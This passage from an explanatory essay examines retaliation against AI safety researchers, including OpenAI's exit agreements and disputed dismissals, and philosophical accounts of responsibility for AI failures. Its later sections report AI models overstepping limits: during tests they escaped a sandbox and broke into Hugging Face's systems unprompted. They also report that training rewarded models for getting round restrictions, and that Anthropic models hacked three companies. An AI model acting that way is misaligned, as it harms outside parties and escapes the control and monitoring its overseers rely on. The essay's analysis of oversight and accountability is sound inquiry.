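2. **Knowledge.** The people who acted against the person knew about the concern, or relied on someone who did.
3. **An adverse act.** The employer did something that left the person worse off.
4. **A causal link.** The concern was at least part of the reason for the adverse act.

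Punishing an employee can be unfair even when the law doesn't protect what the employee did. If the health assistant's maker fired the evaluator merely for calling the doses dangerous, most people would call it retaliation, even in a state where the evaluator had no legal claim.

Discipline may be retaliatory even when the person who orders it doesn't know about the employee's objection. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that a hospital could be liable for firing Vincent Staub, an army reservist, even though the executive who fired him had nothing against his military service. She had relied on complaints from supervisors who did. By the same reasoning, an executive who had never heard of the evaluator's objection could carry out retaliation by relying on a bad review that the lead developer wrote in anger.

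An act can be adverse without reducing a person's pay. Sheila White drove a forklift at a railway yard in Tennessee. After she complained of sexual harassment, her managers moved her to heavier, dirtier work on the tracks at the same wage. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld her claim, ruling that an act counts as adverse if it might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining.

The causal link does not require malice. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trevor Murray, a bank analyst who had reported pressure to slant his research, did not have to prove that his employer, UBS, intended to retaliate. A manager who moves an objector to another team to avoid tension has still acted because of the objection.

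Suppose that two months after the launch, the health assistant's maker dismisses the evaluator for showing three test answers to an outside pharmacist without permission. The evaluator did break the confidentiality rule. An investigator would ask how the company would have treated someone who broke the same rule but had never objected to a launch. The dismissal looks like retaliation if a marketing manager who showed draft answers to a friend received only a warning, and like discipline if the company had fired two other people that year for similar breaches.

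Timing is weaker evidence. A dismissal soon after an objection is suspicious, but the company may have begun the process earlier. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that an employer may go ahead with a step it was already considering. Investigators also look for changes in the employer's explanation, skipped stages in its normal procedure, and criticism of the person's work that first appears in the files after the objection.

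### Open and subtle forms

Dismissal, demotion, suspension and threats of legal action are open forms of retaliation. They leave a dated record, so disputes are usually about why the employer acted. Subtle forms include a less favorable performance review, a missed promotion, dull assignments and exclusion from meetings. An AI company can also restrict someone's access to unreleased models or computing power. An evaluator who loses this access could be unable to do any useful work, even with the same job title and salary.

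Each of these acts has plausible innocent explanations. Companies often restrict access for security reasons, and projects change. The person affected may never learn that a promotion was under discussion. A dated record of assignments, access and reviews from before the objection may therefore be the only way to show that something changed.

A contract that deters people from speaking is not itself retaliation, because no one has yet suffered an adverse act for speaking, but enforcing it against a critic may be. The contract takes effect before anyone has raised a concern and affects everyone who signs, including people who would never have complained. American securities rules separately prohibit impeding someone from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, including through a confidentiality agreement.

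### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company. They also could not disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. The company's documents also let it exclude former staff from the organised sales of equity, so a person could keep their equity but be unable to sell it.

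Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

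The agreements became public in mid-May. Chief executive Sam Altman said the provision on equity embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, and removed that promise from its standard exit papers.

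OpenAI may never have used the power, but a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out. Nobody knows how many former employees had something to say but kept quiet, and the agreements made it harder to find out.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied "monitorability", or how well people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes before it answers. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so safety research can catch up.

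The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dispute back to the summer. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that conceal a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

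Meanwhile, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator examining how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Greenblatt also worked on the investigation, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while a senior manager wanted to keep the company's intellectual property hidden from outsiders.

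On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

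OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three published (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company also said the violations happened more than once and went beyond work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not said publicly what the further breach was.

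In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing the rules as it went. Balesni had checked with his managers. The three denied being the source of the leak, which they said had damaged their own campaign for limits on models that nobody can monitor.

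Korbak says he received no written explanation. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She also says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did that the company considered a breach.

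### Their requests and what followed

The letter, addressed to OpenAI's oversight bodies, asked the company to keep Altman's promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its most capable models, and to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. It also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In a staff memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. thezvi pointed out that the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, so its later conduct is better evidence of its sincerity.

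The dismissals did not end OpenAI's relationship with METR, although the three former employees had feared they would. METR was among the outside assessors that OpenAI took on in November. But according to Mowshowitz, all three saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors had been bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access. OpenAI's restrictions on who may talk to Apollo Research's assessors partly meet the request for clear rules, but clear rules can still discourage people from talking.

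### The four parts applied

| Part | Known | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected act | All three had voiced safety concerns | Whether their contacts with outsiders were authorised | Whether a court would treat their concerns as protected reports |
| Knowledge | Senior staff had heard some of these concerns | Little | Who decided on the dismissals, and what they considered |
| Adverse act | OpenAI dismissed all three | Nothing | Whether managers also spread damaging rumours, as Wang suspects |
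| Causal link | The dismissals followed a leak investigation | Whether the concerns contributed | What the further breaches were, and how OpenAI treated others who did similar things |

The argument that the dismissals were retaliation rests partly on the three employees' prominence in OpenAI's internal debates about safety. Korbak and Balesni also say the reasons they heard concerned contact with safety organisations. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which committed it to working with outside evaluators. Koch and two co-authors, who support whistleblowers, argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so.

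On the other side, the leak investigation had a specific trigger, and OpenAI had tolerated the researchers' criticism for some time. Korbak had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The researchers reported that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and there is no sign that the company dismissed most of them. Criticism alone was evidently not enough to get someone fired, though it could have made OpenAI less forgiving of a breach.

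It would help most to know what happened to the other people the security team questioned. OpenAI says using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If colleagues with no record of safety advocacy had used Signal in the same way with outsiders and kept their jobs, the evidence of retaliation would be much stronger.

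The two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether OpenAI retaliated. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for telling METR too much, it punished him both for how he handled information and for how he helped a safety investigation. Whether that is retaliation depends on what he was authorized to share as METR's contact. OpenAI says its policies made this clear, but Korbak says it was still being worked out.

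The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth before safety. Proof of such a culture would make retaliation more plausible, but it would not show why managers dismissed these three people. The public evidence justifies an independent inquiry, but not a confident verdict for either side.

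### Other disputed dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had accused them of leaking, but that it was not clear what. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

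If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he had nearly direct evidence of the causal link, because his employer named the protected act as a reason. Korbak and his colleagues say they received only vague explanations. thezvi suggests the earlier case may have influenced the later one, because being explicit with Aschenbrenner had made OpenAI look worse.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT have erotic conversations, and had questioned whether the company could keep teenagers from using it. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Unlike a charge of mishandling secrets, this accusation concerns conduct unrelated to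 her objection. An investigator could therefore examine the discrimination complaint on its own evidence, including whether it was made before or after the dispute over adult mode began.

Attaullah Baig's dispute with Meta is about security at WhatsApp, not AI, but it shows how an employer and an employee can interpret the same performance record differently. Meta dismissed Baig in February 2025, and he sued that September. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, that he had warned senior executives including Mark Zuckerberg, and that critical reviews began within days of his first warning. Meta says that his work was poor, that several senior engineers had independently judged it below standard, and that the Labor Department had rejected his retaliation complaint. Reviews written before his first warning would be the best evidence of whether the criticism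 was new.

### Secrecy and motive

AI companies have good reasons to punish leaks, which can help competitors and thieves. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that ignores leaks may weaken its legal position. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR but excludes model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. The alleged leak at OpenAI also concerned an architecture.

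A breach of confidentiality is an especially convenient pretext for retaliation because safety researchers handle secrets every day and often need to consult outsiders. A determined investigator can probably find a doubtful message in most of their histories. A breach is therefore little evidence of the employer's motive unless the employer enforces the rule equally.

Outsiders rarely see the evidence that would show whether a dismissal was retaliation. An employer that says little may be protecting a colleague's privacy, avoiding a defamation claim or guarding the information that leaked, or it may have nothing convincing to say. A short statement hardly helps outsiders tell which. Dismissed employees also choose what to disclose, and may not know everything the investigators found. A lawsuit can force both sides to produce documents, but many disputes end in private arbitration or a confidential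 settlement.

If a company wants people to believe it, it could ask an outside lawyer acceptable to both sides to read the file and the records of comparable cases. The lawyer could then publish a single conclusion about whether the company applied the rule equally, without revealing the secret or any private messages.

### How often people suffer for reporting

Surveys differ widely on how many people face retaliation after reporting misconduct, largely because they count different things. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct at work in 2020 said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Its definition of retaliation includes being ignored by colleagues. In a 2010 survey of American federal employees, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they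 had faced threats or reprisals. An Australian study published in 2008 found that about 22% of public servants who had made a report felt that managers or colleagues had treated them badly afterwards.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These were major scandals in which the employee's name became public, so they are a poor guide to what happens after a routine hotline report, but a better one for an AI researcher considering an interview about a dangerous model.

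All these figures rely on people's own accounts of why something happened to them. Some people will have mistaken ordinary decisions for punishment, and others will never have learned why they missed a promotion. None of the studies measured the rate of retaliation at AI laboratories.

### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when a rule, or an employer's treatment of one person, deters others from speaking. It depends on what colleagues believe, so a well-justified dismissal can have the same effect as retaliation if nobody hears the reasons for it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal one month could lead to dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess where the line was.

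Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company. But frightened employees are unlikely to say they are afraid under their own names, so better evidence may be slow to appear. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI (Fortune, 2024). He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

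Research in other industries suggests that more people report problems when they expect retaliation to cost them less. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that when American states raised unemployment benefits, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator. AI researchers with valuable equity have more to lose than unemployment benefits could replace, so financial protection would have to be much larger to have a similar effect on them.

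OpenAI could measure part of the effect by comparing how many safety concerns reached its Compliance team before and after October 2026, though a fall could also mean that staff had fewer worries. An outside organisation could survey employees anonymously about whether they had kept a concern to themselves since the dismissals, and why.

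## What it means to be responsible for a system's failure

If colleagues are afraid to raise a doubt, or a manager overrules it, a dangerous system may reach the public and hurt people. Investigators will then ask who was responsible, which could mean what caused the harm, whose job it was to prevent it, who has to pay, or who deserves blame. These questions often have different answers.

### Hart's ship captain

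In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to separate the main senses of "responsible". The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he insisted that winter storms were responsible. Doctors decided that he was responsible for his actions, and courts held him legally responsible for the deaths.

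| Sense | The captain | The health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | His drunkenness helped to wreck the ship | The wrong doses and the decision to release the product led to the injuries |
| Role | A captain has a duty to keep passengers safe | The lead developer has a duty to recommend only products that are safe enough |
| Liability | Courts can punish him or make him pay | The company may have to compensate injured users |
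| Capacity | He could understand and control what he did | The lead developer can do this, but few people think a chatbot can |

A storm can cause a wreck but has no duties. A safety officer whose job is to prevent injuries may do it well and still see someone injured. Courts often make a company pay for an employee's mistake even if its directors did nothing wrong.

People are blameworthy if they deserve criticism or resentment for what they did, and answerable if others can fairly demand an explanation. Antony Duff, another legal philosopher, argued in *Answering for Crime* (2007) that people can be answerable for an act without being guilty, because they may have a justification or an excuse. The lead developer owes the injured users an explanation of why the launch went ahead, but might not be to blame if a pharmacist had wrongly certified the doses as safe.

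### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people deserve blame for a harm only if they meet two conditions. The control condition requires that they had enough influence over their actions and the consequences. The knowledge condition requires that they knew they were doing wrong or risking harm, or were at fault for not knowing.

Responsibility depends on control and knowledge, and both come in degrees. An evaluator without a veto has less control over a launch than the lead developer does. An executive who has read only a summary of the tests knows less than someone who has read the transcripts.

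Control may not require that a person could have changed the outcome. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who does wrong for his own reasons, unaware that another person would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. He could not have avoided the act, but many readers still blame him. Philosophers dispute the example, but if it is sound, a lead developer who willingly recommends a dangerous launch cannot escape blame by showing that the executives would have gone ahead anyway.

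### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone to blame for a harm to which many people each contributed a little. He was writing about governments, where dozens of officials may shape one policy. Thompson preferred to judge each official on what that official contributed and knew. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, which is unfair if that person could not have known about the fault, and blaming the whole organisation equally, which treats those who objected like those who pushed the policy through.

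The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers had made errors, but the manufacturer had also removed the mechanical safety locks used in earlier models, tested the machine poorly and at first dismissed hospitals' reports. Nissenbaum identified three other habits that help people in computing avoid blame. They treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and their companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

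The health assistant involves even more people, because researchers at another firm trained the model on which it runs.

Ibo van de Poel and colleagues defined the problem more strictly in 2012, saying that it arises only if people can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible. The health assistant case probably does not qualify, because the lead developer knew about the dangerous answers and recommended release.

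It might qualify if the facts were different. Suppose the evaluator had saved the transcripts in a shared folder, as company rules required, and the lead developer had good reason to believe a pharmacist was checking them. The pharmacist's contract covered only the reference material, and the executives saw that every form was complete. Each of them might have behaved reasonably, even though together they had the information and power to stop the launch.

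A company can reduce this risk by giving one named person the duty, time and authority to check that someone qualified has read the results. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A junior employee who signs a safety form but can't delay a release is in that position.

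### How decisive was each person?

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a way to measure how much one person's act mattered when several people contributed to an outcome. They first ask whether the act was a cause at all. If it was, they find the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that act alone decided the outcome. Calling this number k, they define the degree of responsibility as:

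1/(k + 1)

Suppose a committee of five decides whether to release a product, release needs three votes, and all five vote in favour. If one member had voted against, the product would still have been released with four votes. That member's vote becomes decisive only if two colleagues also switch, leaving exactly three votes in favour. So k is 2, and each member scores 1/3. The score rises as the vote gets closer:

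| Vote | Other votes that must change (k) | Score of each person in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who votes against release scores 0, because that vote did not help cause the release. Now suppose the chief executive can veto the release and chooses not to. A veto would have stopped it however the committee voted, so k is 0 and the chief executive scores 1. Each committee member still scores 1/3 after a unanimous vote.

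The health assistant needed both the lead developer's recommendation and the executives' approval. If withholding either would have stopped the launch, the lead developer scores 1, and so does any executive with a veto. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, so one person's responsibility does not reduce another's.

The same measure can apply to silence. Suppose five engineers know that the doses are dangerous and none of them objects. If a single objection would have stopped the launch, each engineer's silence was decisive and each scores 1. If it would have taken at least three objections, each scores 1/3. An engineer may feel less responsible because four colleagues also kept quiet, which is justified under this measure only if one objection would not have been enough.

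The measure can give people the same score even when their power differs. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a case with three people in which the third could change the outcome by acting with either of the other two. Suppose a launch will stop only if the lead developer and at least one of two engineers object, and all three stay silent. Each person's silence would be decisive if one other person had objected, so they all score 1/2. But stopping the launch requires the lead developer, while either engineer could provide the second objection.

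The paper's alternative draws on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who act together. To calculate it, one lists every order in which the three could object and counts how often each person's objection is the one that stops the launch. The lead developer's objection is decisive in four of the six possible orders and each engineer's in one, so the lead developer gets 2/3 and each engineer 1/6. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, these shares always add up to 1. They suit an inquiry comparing people within one team, but they can make everyone's share look small when a team is large.

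*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites research suggesting that Chockler and Halpern's measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. People also consider what is normal, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refined definition of cause that allows for this. If the lead developer skipped a required review while the engineers did their usual work, most people would name the skipped review as the cause, even if the product could not have existed without the engineers.

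### What each person believed

A person's action can be decisive in causing a failure even if the person had no idea of the danger. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, separate from the degree of responsibility. To calculate it, they list the situations the person thought possible before acting, work out the person's degree of responsibility in each, and average the results, weighting each by how likely the person thought that situation was.

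"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. After they fire, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have a degree of 0. But if each marksman thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

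In the health assistant's case, suppose the lead developer has read the transcripts and puts the chance that the launch will injure someone at 90%. The chief executive has read only a reassuring summary and puts it at 10%. Either could have stopped the launch, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 if an injury follows. The lead developer's degree of blame is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, and the chief executive's is 0.1.

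A chief executive could keep that figure low by never asking for the full results. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor should have believed after reading the medical literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. If the chief executive should have read the transcripts, and reading them would have raised the estimate to 90%, the degree of blame by the second standard is 0.9. The formula does not determine which standard an investigator should use, because that depends on what the chief executive's job required.

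A committee member's degree of blame also depends on how they expect their colleagues to vote. If a member puts the chance of injury at 90% and is certain that all five members will vote for release, their degree of blame is 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3. A member who also votes for release and makes the same estimate of injury, but expects a vote of 3 to 2, has a degree of blame of 0.9. This difference is strange if both members thought they were approving something dangerous.

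The measures can differ greatly from moral judgment. If all ten marksmen in the firing squad instead knowingly fire live bullets, and any one shot would have killed, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/10. Most people would hold all ten fully to blame. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American injury law is also reluctant to reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another helped cause the damage. If two people throw stones and break a valuable bottle, its owner may be able to recover the full price from either.

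Neither measure takes into account why people acted or what else they could have done. An executive who approves the health assistant to help patients who cannot see a doctor gets the same scores as one who approves it to earn a bonus, if they have the same vote and beliefs. The scores also stay the same whether a safer product was available the next day or would have taken ten years to build. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternatives, and suggested that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they call responsibility. Their method helps an investigator find out who could have changed an outcome and what they expected, but the investigator still has to judge whether those people had a good reason to act as they did.

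### Matthias's responsibility gap

All these calculations assume that somebody could have foreseen the harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this assumption fails for some machines that learn. A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems called for but no person meets the conditions for blame. The argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
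2. A learning machine acts on patterns it has acquired from data or experience, which its makers did not write and may be unable to inspect.
3. Its makers and users therefore cannot predict or control some of what it does.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So when such behaviour causes harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines or face harms that no one can be held responsible for in the traditional sense. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which a large team can lose track of who is to blame for a fault in an ordinary machine. A responsibility gap could arise even if one person built, tested and released the machine alone.

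Language models fit the second step well, and the health assistant's engineers could not have predicted which user would receive a dangerous dose. If the argument succeeds, a developer who knows little about a model's behaviour is safer from blame than one who understands it thoroughly.

### Replies to the argument

The argument is weakest where it infers a lack of control from unpredictable outputs. Developers can predict the kind of harm that wrong answers will do, even though they often cannot predict a particular answer. After the system recommended three dangerous doses in 200 conversations, the lead developer knew that some users would receive more of them.

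Courts have long accepted this kind of reasoning. In 1963 Britain's House of Lords considered the case of a boy in Edinburgh who had knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that workers had left unattended. The lamp caused an explosion that severely burned him. The judges held the workers' employer liable because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury from an unattended lamp, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

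If investigators describe a harm broadly enough, they can always call it foreseeable, since every developer knows that a model might do something bad. A fairer standard is whether the developer could have foreseen the harm in enough detail to know what precaution to take. For example, a developer who foresees that an assistant might recommend adult doses for children would know to test it with questions about children.

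Blame can also be traced to an earlier choice. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when the storm came, but he was sober when he started drinking. Nobody at the health company can control the assistant's reply to a user at three in the morning, but people there chose how much to test, whether to monitor conversations and when to launch. The philosopher Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 that tracing works only if the person could foresee the later harm when making the earlier choice. The knowledge condition therefore still applies, and investigators need to find the time when somebody still had control and ask what they knew then.

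Together these replies close most of the alleged gap for the health assistant, but not all of it. A team might test a product carefully, and the product might still cause a kind of injury no expert had imagined. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is missing in that case.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the gap seems unavoidable only to those who expect responsibility to take a single form. Even if nobody deserves blame, people can still demand an explanation, and the developers can still change the product. Trystan Goetze goes further in *Mind the Gap* (2022), arguing that developers are so closely connected to what their systems do that they ought to take responsibility for the harm even when they are not at fault. A parent does something similar by apologising and paying for a window that their child has broken.

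Taking responsibility in this way helps victims, who may need money and an explanation more than they need a culprit. But it can also protect people who are at fault. If a company apologises and pays before anyone has asked who ignored a warning, the public may never learn that someone did.

Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a responsibility gap would be a problem. If no one did anything wrong, "nobody is to blame" is the correct answer, as it is after many natural disasters. Insurance or a law that makes companies pay regardless of fault could still compensate the victims.

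*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, gives a good reason to remain concerned. Besides the lack of anyone to blame, it identifies three other gaps: people may be unable to explain a system's behaviour to those it affects, officials may be unable to account for it to the public, and developers may not feel obliged to prevent harm. Compensation does little about any of these three. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that organisations and laws, as well as technology, create such gaps. They recommend designing systems so that they respond to relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The health company would then have to choose someone to answer for the assistant before the launch, when the choice could still prevent an injury.

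### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

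People at OpenAI had made several decisions that affected whether the models could behave as they did, although the behaviour surprised the company and so looks at first like the sort of case Matthias had in mind. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they ran the tests with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released products have, because they wanted to learn what the models were capable of. The company expected its sandbox to contain the models, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

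Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had also warned top executives by email, months earlier, that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said nobody added further security measures. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

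More warnings followed. In late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team made repairs, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know the full significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

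The decision to resume the tests in July was probably decisive, because the intrusion on Hugging Face grew out of the resumed tests. Whoever could have refused would score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The on-call staff are harder to score, because if they had stopped the test in June, their colleagues might have repaired the system and started again, as they did in July.

It was foreseeable that a model might escape its test environment, since sandboxes exist to prevent this, though the exact course of the intrusion may not have been. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to fix the weaknesses they used, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The argument for a responsibility gap is therefore weak here.

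The case for responsibility is a little stronger for the way OpenAI trained the main model. The company found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions to complete a task, which may have made them more likely to do so in the July tests. Nobody appears to have intended this. But as OpenAI points out, researchers have known for about a decade that models can learn to earn rewards by cheating, so its engineers had reason to look for the problem.

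The knowledge condition is the main obstacle to blaming any one person. A team noticed something in May, other staff assessed an alert in June, and the leaders in charge in July lacked some of the information. Sources quoted by The Decoder said that OpenAI often ran many evaluations at once, that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, and that the test system had no monitoring by default. An on-call engineer facing hundreds of signals may have made a reasonable mistake, since signals that seem obvious after an intrusion may have looked minor before it. Managers have less of an excuse, because they could have run fewer tests at once or paid for more monitoring.

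If the account of the emails is accurate, the executives who received them are the strongest candidates for blame, because they controlled the schedule and knew that employees thought the monitoring was inadequate. Reducing safeguards for a test can be justified, since safeguards could hide what a model can do, but it makes containment and monitoring more important. The executives might reply that the warning was too general to suggest a danger to outsiders, or that they had good reason to trust the sandbox. The full emails would help show whether either reply is true.

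The public record does not support blaming a named individual. In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. This account of their roles does not show that Brockman or Stuckey approved the reduced safeguards or the decision to resume testing.

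OpenAI has only partly answered for the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman avoided questions at a press event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on 26 August and admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to a second Fortune article (2026), the company also asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the May observation, the June alert and the security incident of 5 July, which matter more for judging people than what the models did afterwards. In September, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, told Altman that OpenAI's answers to his questions were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he requested.

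Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That makes deliberate wrongdoing unlikely, but a company can be legally liable for carelessness even if it meant no harm. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents, Sabin reported.

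Responsibility can also be divided between companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. It said this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, Lau and colleagues reported. If each company reasonably believed the other had checked the connection, neither may deserve much blame for the error itself. Investigators would then need to find out whether anyone had the job of confirming the models were offline before the test began.

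## What the lead developer answers for

The lead developer on an AI project is usually responsible for confirming that a system is ready. Company rules rarely spell out what that responsibility includes, but much of it follows from the powers that come with it.

### Four duties

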